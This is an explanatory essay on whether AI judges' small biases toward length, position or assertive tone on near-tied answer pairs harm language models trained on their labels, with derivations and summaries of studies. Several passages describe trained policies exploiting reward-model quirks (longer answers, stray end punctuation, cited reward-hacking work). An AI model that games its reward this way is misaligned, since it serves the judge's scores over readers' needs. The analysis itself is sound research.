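# Does AI judges' bias on near-tied answers harm the models trained on their labels?

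## How AI judges' preferences train a language model, and what is disputed

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it more likely to continue a prompt than to answer it. Developers then train it further on labels that mark which of two answers to a prompt is better. If people provide the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If another language model provides them, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the model that compares or scores the answers is called an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data in RLHF training. In that method, a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle. AI labels are attractive largely because they are cheaper, and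 *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) estimates that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

AI judges also have preferences that may not reflect quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the twelve picked the longer answer more often than the annotators did, and on average the judges favoured whichever answer came first. Length and an assertive tone are examples of traits, features of an answer that a judge may favour regardless of its quality. A slight preference for a trait seldom changes the verdict when one answer is plainly better, but it can decide a near-tie, a pair whose answers differ little in true quality. That verdict then goes into the training data. Whether this does the trained model real harm or has only a minor effect is an open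 question.

### One pair, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks why bread dough needs to rest, and the policy (the model being trained) writes two answers. Both are correct and clear. One is 90 words long and the other is 140, but the extra 50 words make it neither better nor worse.

A judge then labels the pair. Lee and colleagues gave their judge the task instructions, the input and both candidates, then read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word. They did this twice, with the order of the candidates reversed, and averaged the results. For the bread answers, that might give 0.55 for the longer and 0.45 for the shorter. They kept these fractions as soft labels, which preserved how close the judge's preference was to a tie.

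Many preference datasets record which of two answers won but not by how much. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a widely used open dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. For the detailed ratings, GPT-4 scored all four together so that it would hold them to one standard. Developers then pair the answers and mark the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Once they drop the scores, a pair scored 7.5 and 7.0 enters training in the same form as a pair scored 9 and 2.

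From here there are three common routes into the policy.

**A reward model plus reinforcement learning.** Developers train a separate model, the reward model, to give any answer a single number. They link these numbers to the labels by the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

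Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 0.2 gives it 55%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. So if the longer answer wins 55% of a large set of tied pairs, and nothing else separates the answers, the best fit gives the longer answer a reward 0.2 higher.

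The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates new answers, the reward model gives each one a score $r$, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The strength of the penalty is β (beta), and a smaller β means stronger optimization. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the policy that this procedure would reach at its optimum. Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

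Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of the bread answers. Under that formula, with β at 1, a reward lead of 0.2 raises the longer answer's probability to 55%, which matches the judge's preference. With β at 0.1, the same lead multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and raises the probability to 88%. Training runs generally stop short of the optimum, and a reward model that has also learned from many clear-cut pairs may give length more or less than 0.2. Still, a weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in the policy, and how strong depends largely on β.

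**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. They turned the formula around, so that the change in an answer's probability since the reference model stands in for its reward. The policy then trains directly on the pairs by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

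where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If the judge chose the 140-word answer about bread, each step on this pair raises that answer's probability relative to the shorter one's.

It takes very little data to change a small model this way. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge labelled 382 pairs twice, and the 307 that received the same label both times became the preference data. A first DPO run used 89 of these pairs and took four and a half minutes of computing. The resulting model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons on held-out prompts, lost 2 and tied 4. The two texts in each pair differed in length by at most 100 characters, which leaves little room for a length bias; most datasets set no such limit.

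In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a judge can score answers during training, so no stored pairs of answers are needed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had the policy write eight answers to each prompt and a judge score every answer from 0 to 9. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so an answer's score could be fractional. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the mean more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

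Dividing by the standard deviation matters for near-ties because it can give a small score gap the same weight as a large one. If four long answers score 7.1 and four equally good short ones score 7.0, the mean is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the long answers get +1 and the short ones −1. Four answers at 9 and four at 2 would get the same values. Liu and colleagues also ran GRPO without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because they had found that the penalty did not improve results.

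GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a way around this for models that use software tools. The judge compares each pair among four attempts, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and each attempt's total is its reward. These comparisons recover real differences that a coarse label would hide, but they also let any bias in the judge affect the rewards.

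### Bias is not noise

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair is longer. Coin flips would pick the longer answer about 500 times, give or take 16, while a judge with a slight bias toward longer answers might pick it 550 times. With 100,000 pairs, the coin's share would move closer to 50%, but the judge's would stay at 55%. The random variation in the coin flips is noise, which averages out over many labels. Because bias keeps pushing labels in the same direction, more data makes the pattern easier for a model to learn.

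Actual judges show both random inconsistency and consistent bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Repetition reduces this inconsistency, and eleven votes were enough, on average, to recover the fifty-vote verdict with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't remove a bias that all the votes share, and one of the two models favoured the first-shown answer on 21 of the 29 tasks. Swapping the order of the answers can cancel a preference for the first position, but not a preference for longer answers.

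The invented figure of 550 may be too low. When human annotators in a study by Mikhailov and colleagues called a tie and an AI judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, or 687 times in 1,000. The share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Some of this could be good judgment, since longer answers often contain more, and a tie called by a single annotator does not prove that two answers are equal. For overall quality, the judges preferred the longer answer as often as the annotators did when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long. Adding judges would not average out all of their differences from the annotators. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict against the annotator's,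 most often naming a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

A policy in training may respond differently to bias and to noise. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested something close to this in 814 reinforcement learning runs, which taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One of their graders made errors with no pattern: it rewarded an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, so the policy had memorized which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions the figure was 35–36%, which is chance. When a grader instead rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. These graders marked single answers right or wrong and did not compare pairs, so the result applies to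 near-ties only by analogy. But it is what one would expect if the effects of noise are limited to the training questions while the effects of bias carry over to new ones.

### How common near-ties are

The effect of near-ties depends partly on how common they are. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose scores run up to 10. In the paper's plot, roughly half of the pairs have a score gap below 1.0. However, its counts by threshold are 18,653 pairs below 1.0 and 30,653 below 1.5, which suggests that the plotted half includes gaps of exactly 1.0. The gap is below 0.5 in 7,387 pairs, about one in eight. Some of these pairs are tied at 7.0 but still have one answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

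These are judged gaps, the differences between the AI judge's scores. The true gap, the real difference in quality, can be larger or smaller. Pang and colleagues warn that the scores may be noisy or inaccurate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows how much the two gaps can differ. Its judge, GPT-5, scored answers on a scale of 0 to 100 but used only about twenty distinct values, so ties were common. When asked to compare the same answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of the 3,662 pairs where its scores had tied but the reference standard had a preference, and it was right in 78.5%. Many judged ties therefore hide a real difference that the judge can find. A judge may also make the opposite error and score two equally good answers half a point apart only because one is longer.

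Another way to estimate the share of near-ties is to count how often people call a tie, though the result depends on what they compare. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% per pair of models, rising to 21.1% where the models are closely matched. Annotators in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues called a tie in 13.8% of judgments of overall quality and in 72.4% of judgments of truthfulness. Preference training often draws both answers from the same model, so its tie rate is presumably closer to that of closely matched models. A reasonable estimate is that true near-ties make up between a tenth and a half of typical preference data, depending largely on how close two answers must be to count as a near-tie.

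### Where the disagreement lies

Near-ties do harm only if the judge is biased, the bias decides near-ties, training picks up the pattern, optimization amplifies it, and users end up worse off. There is good evidence for the bias, and the 68.7% figure makes it likely that bias decides at least some near-ties. The later steps are harder to establish. Any step can also fail. For example, clear-cut pairs may outweigh the near-ties, a strong penalty may keep the policy close to the reference model, or users may not mind the result.

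When two answers are equally good, picking either one does no harm on that pair, so a label that favours the 140-word answer about bread is not a mistake. Any harm has to come from the policy generalizing from thousands of such labels to prompts where the extra words make the answer worse for the reader. Counting mistaken labels therefore cannot settle whether the bias does harm.

"Harm" also has more than one meaning, and people who seem to disagree about near-ties may be using different ones. The simplest is lower overall quality, usually measured by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred to another's. In this sense, a biased judge does harm if, for example, people choose the resulting model's answers less often than those of a model trained on unbiased labels.

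A policy can also drift in one trait while its overall quality holds steady or improves. Lee and colleagues noticed that their policies wrote longer answers than the model they had started from, whether people or an AI judge gave the feedback, and human raters still preferred those policies after a correction for length. One could reasonably argue that this drift did no damage, though others might still object to it because longer answers take more time to read and an assertive tone can make readers trust an answer more than its content warrants.

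Errors in rare but serious cases are the hardest to detect. In Yue and Vance's experiments, one judge set to be strict rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, in a training set of 750 questions. After training, the policy replied "I don't know" to 98% of 187 questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which were in the training set. It lost about as many correct answers in total as it would have with an equally strict judge that rejected answers at random, so neither its accuracy nor its rate of "I don't know" revealed the problem. A win rate over ordinary prompts could also easily fail to show the loss of a more serious category, such as warnings about drug interactions.

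## The case that the effect is minor

Someone who accepts that AI judges are biased can still doubt that the bias does much damage. The case rests on four premises:

1. Policies trained on AI labels turn out about as good as policies trained on human labels.
2. People also favour longer and more confident answers, so a judge adds little bias that human labels would have avoided.
3. Near-ties teach the policy little, because clear-cut pairs pull harder and more consistently.
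4. A wrong label on a near-tie costs at most the true gap, which is small by definition.

These premises don't all support the same conclusion. If human and AI labels give equal results, replacing people with an AI judge does no extra harm. But both sets of labels could still harm the policy if people share the judge's biases. The claims about near-ties would apply whoever did the labelling.

The argument that near-ties teach a reward model little is clearest for soft labels. With a label of 0.55, training stops widening the gap between the two answers' scores once the longer answer leads by 0.2. With a label of 0.95 on a clear-cut pair, it keeps widening the gap until the lead is nearly 3. The argument is weaker for labels that record only the winner.

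### What a wrong label can cost

Suppose one answer deserves 7.0 out of 10 and the other 6.9, and the judge picks the second because it is longer. If a model trained on this label learns to write the second answer, the reader gets an answer that is 0.1 points worse, which few readers would notice.

The same reasoning covers any pair. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality, and suppose the judge adds a bonus of up to $b$ points for a trait it likes. The judge can then pick the worse answer only if the true gap is no larger than the bonus:

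$$q_{\text{better}} - q_{\text{worse}} \le b$$

A bias worth half a point can't make the judge choose an answer that is two points worse. It has the most influence when two answers are nearly tied, which is when choosing the worse one does the least harm.

The total loss can be roughly estimated from the UltraFeedback pairs with a judged gap below 0.5, which make up about 12% of the dataset. Suppose these gaps are the true ones, and a half-point bonus for length makes the judge choose the longer answer every time. If the longer answer is worse in half of these pairs, and the average gap is 0.25, the loss averaged over the whole dataset is 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.015 points. A judge that chose at random on the same pairs would lose the same amount, so the bias does no more harm than noise on the labelled pairs themselves.

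Strong optimization doesn't break this bound by itself. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true objective for a policy π, meaning the average quality of its answers minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the same objective with the judge's bonus included. If the bonus always lies between 0 and $b$, then $\hat J$ is never below $J$ and never more than $b$ above it. Now compare $\hat\pi$, the policy that is best by the judge's scores, with $\pi^*$, the policy that is best in truth:

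$$J(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi) - b \ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^*) - b \ \ge\ J(\pi^*) - b$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. So even if β is tiny and the policy always writes the version the judge favors, it falls at most $b$ short of the best achievable result.

The weak point is the assumption that the bonus never exceeds $b$. A bias toward polite opening sentences probably has a ceiling, but a bias toward length may not. If the judge gives 0.1 points for every 50 extra words, the bonus in the bread example is 0.1. A policy that adds 500 words gains a full point, so it can lose up to a point of quality without lowering its score. A judge that reads the bloated answer may mark it down for padding. But a reward model fitted only to pairs that differ by 50 words has no training data on such answers, and it may keep adding the bonus. The argument therefore limits the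 damage to the policy only if the bonus stays small on everything the policy might learn to write, not just on the labelled pairs.

### The evidence from human rankings

The best-known evidence that the bonus stays small in practice comes from Lee and colleagues at Google. They trained pairs of policies that differed in whether humans or an AI had labelled the data. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, to give helpful replies in a dialogue, and to give harmless replies to users who often asked for something dangerous. Human annotators had already labelled the datasets, which held about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then gave the same comparisons soft labels, averaged over both orders of the answers.

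Each set of labels was then used to train a reward model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The policies were copies of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest version used. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was light, with β at about 0.05. At that setting, the formula for the optimal policy would turn a reward lead of 0.2 for the longer bread answer into a 98% chance of producing it over the shorter one. The policies could therefore greatly exaggerate whatever their reward models scored highly.

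Three people then ranked each set of answers from the policies and the baseline, the model before reinforcement learning. They could not declare ties. The table gives the win rates and an estimate of what they would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
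| Human-labelled policy against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-labelled against human-labelled | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the uncorrected differences between the AI-labelled and human-labelled policies was statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately, because many were equally safe and hard to rank. They found 88% of the AI-labelled policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the baseline.

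These results are more striking because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences than those trained on human labels. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the model trained on AI labels picked the human favourite 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 79.3%. For helpful dialogue, the rates were 67.8% and 76.0%. A sceptic would say that many of the extra errors fell on pairs where either answer would do, so they didn't noticeably worsen the policies. That explanation is consistent with the results, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

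They also tried a much weaker labeller, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which agreed with the human annotators on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. The policy trained on the weaker model's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After correcting for length, both policies won 59% of the time. If a drop of about 15 points in agreement makes so little difference, a slight bias on near-ties ought to make even less.

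### How far those results reach

The comparison with the weak labeller is less reassuring than it looks, partly because of the kind of mistake that labeller made. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the summaries, PaLM 2 Extra-Small chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs. Averaging the two readings pulls the labels for those pairs towards 0.5, where the reward model learns almost nothing from them. Many of the labeller's errors were therefore probably weak labels rather than confident wrong ones. Averaging would not remove a consistent preference for longer summaries.

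The other reason is that win rates against a baseline can miss differences between two policies. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues changed only the labelling prompt, which raised agreement with human annotators from 76.1% to 78.0%. The two resulting policies beat the baseline 63% and 67% of the time, a gap about as small as the one between 68% and 71%. But when raters compared the two directly, they preferred the policy with the better-aligned labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. A small gain in label quality therefore improved the policy, at least in this case. Lee and colleagues compared the policies from the strong and weak labellers only through the baseline, so they could easily have missed a similar difference.

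Lee and colleagues measured the 78.0% agreement on summaries using only pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which left out most near-ties. They compared it with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs, but that estimate covered the whole dataset, so the comparison favors the judge. The reward models, however, learned from the full training sets, including near-ties, so the equal win rates reflect any effect of the near-tie labels.

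Those win rates don't show changes that both policies share, however, such as longer summaries. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, the human-labelled policy's 161 and the AI-labelled policy's 164. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary a rater would prefer from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. This lowered the AI-labelled policy's win rate against the baseline from 71% to 59%, so more than half of its margin above 50% was associated with longer summaries. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is imprecise, and it may remove some real quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy was meaningfully better than the baseline after the length correction.

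A sceptic can fairly reply that human labels produced nearly all of the same growth, 29 of the 32 characters. That supports the premise that people share the judge's preference for length, though their preferences on other traits may differ. It doesn't show that the growth was harmless. Both kinds of policy also often ended summaries with stray full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward models scored such endings higher. The ratings could not have caught this trivial change, because Lee and colleagues deleted the stray characters before the raters saw the text.

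The way Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may also have hidden larger problems. From each training run they took four saved versions that scored well, had a language model estimate how often each beat the baseline, and read about a dozen outputs themselves. This is sensible, and it would tend to weed out a policy that had visibly gone wrong. The result therefore applies to AI labels used with some care. They also warned that a labeller could pass on its biases and that reinforcement learning could amplify them. For areas such as medicine and law, they recommended trained human experts as the standard.

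### Whether parity has held since

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and today's judges are far more capable. More recent comparisons suggest that AI labels still match ordinary human labels, but not labels that people have checked carefully.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label a dialogue dataset and a set of summaries, then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the trained models' outputs against those of the model before DPO. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of comparisons on dialogue and 59.2% on summaries, while the model trained on human labels won 55.7% and 60.2%. On dialogue, training on GPT-4o's labels looks clearly worse than training on human labels.

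But the human labels in that comparison had been cleaned. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of them for dialogue and 20% for summaries. Policies trained on the original labels won only 51.0% of the time on dialogue and 59.4% on summaries. GPT-4o's labels did worse than the originals by 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries, differences that could be chance with about 4,000 test prompts. The two sets of labels therefore worked about equally well, though on dialogue neither clearly improved the model. Cleaning the human labels gained 4.7 points, more than replacing GPT-4o with ordinary annotators did. However, such cleaning mostly removes inconsistency. If the annotators shared a preference for long answers, the reward model would have learned it, and the reversed labels would have matched that preference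 more consistently than the originals.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also found that quick human judgments improved reward models about as much as AI judgments did, and that careful human judgments improved them much more. They started from a model trained on a small set of good preference pairs and added pairs of uncertain quality, filtered in different ways. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when a group of language models did the filtering, and by 2.3 when people did it with search engines, AI assistants and written guidelines for each pair. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, and annotators with the full set of tools added 3.2. The gap between 0.4 and 0.1 is too small to mean much, because the batches of data in the separate test could differ by up to 0.6 points before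 anyone had checked them. These scores are for reward models, and Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

Another result seems to favour the sceptic more strongly. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained very small models (125 million and 500 million parameters) on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and had them label the rest. They then compared policies trained on these labels with policies trained on human labels for the same pairs, measuring how often a separate reward model scored the policy's answer above the answer from before preference training. On the dialogue data, averaged over four sizes of Qwen model, the rate was 67.3% with human labels and 68.1% with labels from an earlier version of the method.

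That tie looks suspicious, because in Afzali and colleagues' own test, labellers trained in the earlier way agreed with human annotators on only about 52% of the dialogue pairs, barely better than chance. The policy can't have learned much from labels that poor about what the annotators wanted. Perhaps DPO improved the policies for reasons that had little to do with the labels, or perhaps the reward model used for scoring gives higher scores for some trait that the small labellers also favoured. In either case the measure can't distinguish good labels from bad ones very well, so a tie on it is weak evidence for parity. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

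The same experiments bear on the premise that near-ties teach little. Afzali and colleagues trained a better labeller, which agreed with the annotators on about 63% of pairs, and weighted each pair by its confidence. A score lead of 0.2 gave a pair a weight of 0.10, and a lead of 2 gave it 0.76. This raised the Qwen average to 73.1%. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence also did better than using all of them. So the low-confidence pairs were not essential, as the sceptic would expect. But removing them improved the policies, which would not have happened if they had taught nothing. Some of those labels apparently harmed the policies, through either bias or plain error. Low confidence also doesn't necessarily mean that the true gap is small, since such a small model may fail to detect a large one.

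Human and AI labels may also be useful for different comparisons. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. They trained reward models on mixtures of the two sources and learned a weight for each pair by calculating how a slight increase in that weight would change the model's error on a small, trusted dataset. The weighted mixtures outperformed either source alone, as well as mixtures that counted every label equally. Lee and colleagues had earlier combined human and AI labels without such weights and gained nothing over human labels alone. The gain from adding AI labels gives some support to the view that their bias does little harm. But part of that gain came from giving less weight to labels that made the reward model worse,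 so a set of labels can be good on average and still include harmful ones.

All of these comparisons use judges with the biases they already had. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, biased their judges on purpose. For summaries of Reddit posts, they adjusted a small judge to favour longer ones until it agreed on 63.1% of pairs with clean labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for human annotators. A policy trained by DPO on 80% biased and 20% clean labels beat the dataset's reference summaries 71.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a policy trained entirely on clean labels. Haiku judged these results, which gives an advantage to the policy trained entirely on its labels. When the judge was a GPT-6 model that had played no part in the labelling, the clean-label policy still did better, winning 77.2% of the time compared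 with 71.9%.

Lee's weak labeller had almost the same rate of agreement, 62.7%, on the same kind of summaries, but using it lowered the score against the baseline by only three points. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, including the training method, the opponent and the standard for a correct label. Still, we would expect this contrast if the type of error matters more than the number of errors. Much of the weak labeller's inconsistency came from the order of the answers, and averaging cancelled it, whereas Xia's judge was biased in one direction throughout.

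A sceptic could reasonably reply that a bias strong enough to bring agreement down to 63% must overturn many clear-cut pairs as well as near-ties. Xia and colleagues came closer to testing bias on near-ties in another task, where the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. There the judge favoured the first-listed answer only when its scores for the two were close. The resulting policy beat the baseline 83.1% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a policy trained on clean labels. But agreement was again only 63.0%, so either a large share of the pairs counted as "close" or the judge was poor even without the bias. And if the order of the answers was unrelated to their content, a bias towards the first would act on the policy as noise. None of these experiments therefore tests the sceptic's claim about a mild bias that decides only near-ties.

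## The case that the effect does real harm

Without a direct test, the case for harm starts from the mathematics of preference training. Training shifts a policy towards the answers that score highest, rather than matching the strength of the judge's preferences. When several answers are equally good, only the judge's bias separates their scores.

### How a small preference grows

Reinforcement learning with a penalty aims for the policy π that maximizes

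$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over those answers. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two become more different.

The solution is the formula already used for the bread answers:

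$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals $\pi^*$.

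The factor $Z$ cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out. Now split the reward into true quality $q$ and a bonus $b$ that the judge's bias adds for a trait. If answer A has the trait and answer B lacks it, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(q_A - q_B + b)/\beta}$$

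When the answers are equally good, $q_A - q_B$ is zero and the factor is $e^{b/\beta}$. With an unbiased judge, the factor would be 1, so tied answers would keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a judge picks the answer with the trait on 55% of ties, and 20% of the reference model's answers have the trait (odds of 1 to 4). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's preference implies a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.22, and the trait appears in 23% of answers. At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and the share is 65%. At β = 0.05, about the value Lee and colleagues used, the factor is 55 and the share is 93%.

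The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger bias. The last row uses 68.7%, the rate at which the judges studied by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the longer answer when annotators saw a tie. Some of that preference may reflect real differences in quality.

| Judge picks the trait on | Share of answers with it at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of ties | 21% | 27% | 36% |
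| 55% of ties | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 68.7% of ties | 35% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

As with the bread answers, actual training may fall short of these figures.

Developers sometimes train in rounds, using the latest policy as the new reference model each time, which lowers the effective β below the one they set. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by $k$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore take the trait to 65%, like one round at 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but training in rounds gave significantly higher true reward, so the equivalence is a poor guide to how much quality suffers.

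Without a penalty, the objective doesn't limit how common a favoured trait can become among tied answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference model could have produced. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to maximizing average reward, and the penalty counteracts the pressure but does not remove it. Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO and no penalty, and in a run like theirs, how far the trait spreads among tied answers would depend mostly on how long training lasts.

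Collecting more labels doesn't shrink the bonus either, because bias does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about human raters whose judgment shifts under stress, but does not measure the effect. The argument applies at least as well to an AI judge, since a single model often labels an entire dataset.

### Losing variety

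A trait that appears in 93% of answers can do harm even if each answer is as good as the one it replaced, because the answers can still be worse as a set. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and told the same one each time, about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. When asked to name a US state, a model said California 95% of the time.

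Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this sameness to a preference for typical text, meaning text that a language model finds probable. They write the reward as true quality plus $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where α is the strength of the preference. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, training raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

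With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so an answer that was twice as likely as another before training would end up about 100 times as likely. That figure is illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to helpfulness ratings and to the average probability per word fragment, while the formula uses rewards and whole answers. Two equally correct answers can also differ in other kinds of quality. And the raters were people, so an AI judge's α could be larger or smaller. Still, a loss of variety would matter to someone who wants ten ideas for a story, though much less to someone asking why bread dough needs to rest. Rating answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the loss.

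### When the trait makes an answer worse

The larger worry is that a preference learned on ties also applies to prompts where the trait does damage. In the bounded-loss argument, the sceptic accepts this but holds that the policy can never lose more than the bonus $b$. If the trait lowers an answer's quality by $c$, the best policy multiplies the trait's odds by $e^{(b-c)/\beta}$, so the trait becomes more common wherever the bonus exceeds the loss in quality.

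With the same bonus of 0.20 and β = 0.05, the trait's share rises from 20% to 93% on prompts where it doesn't lower answer quality. Where it lowers quality by 0.15, its share still rises, to 41%, but where it lowers quality by 0.30, its share falls to about 3%. The policy therefore overuses the trait only where it does little or no damage. The bonus can outweigh a loss of at most 0.20, which is small, since an unbiased judge would pick the better of two answers that far apart only 55% of the time.

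So for a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as an opening compliment, the sceptic's bound holds, and average quality should barely fall. But this assumes that the reward model's scores reflect any harm the trait does. An assertive tone is harmless in an answer about bread dough, but it can mislead the reader in an answer about whether two drugs interact when the evidence is mixed. A judge that lacks this information may score a confident answer and a cautious one as nearly equal, even though the cautious one is much better, and then choose the confident one for its tone.

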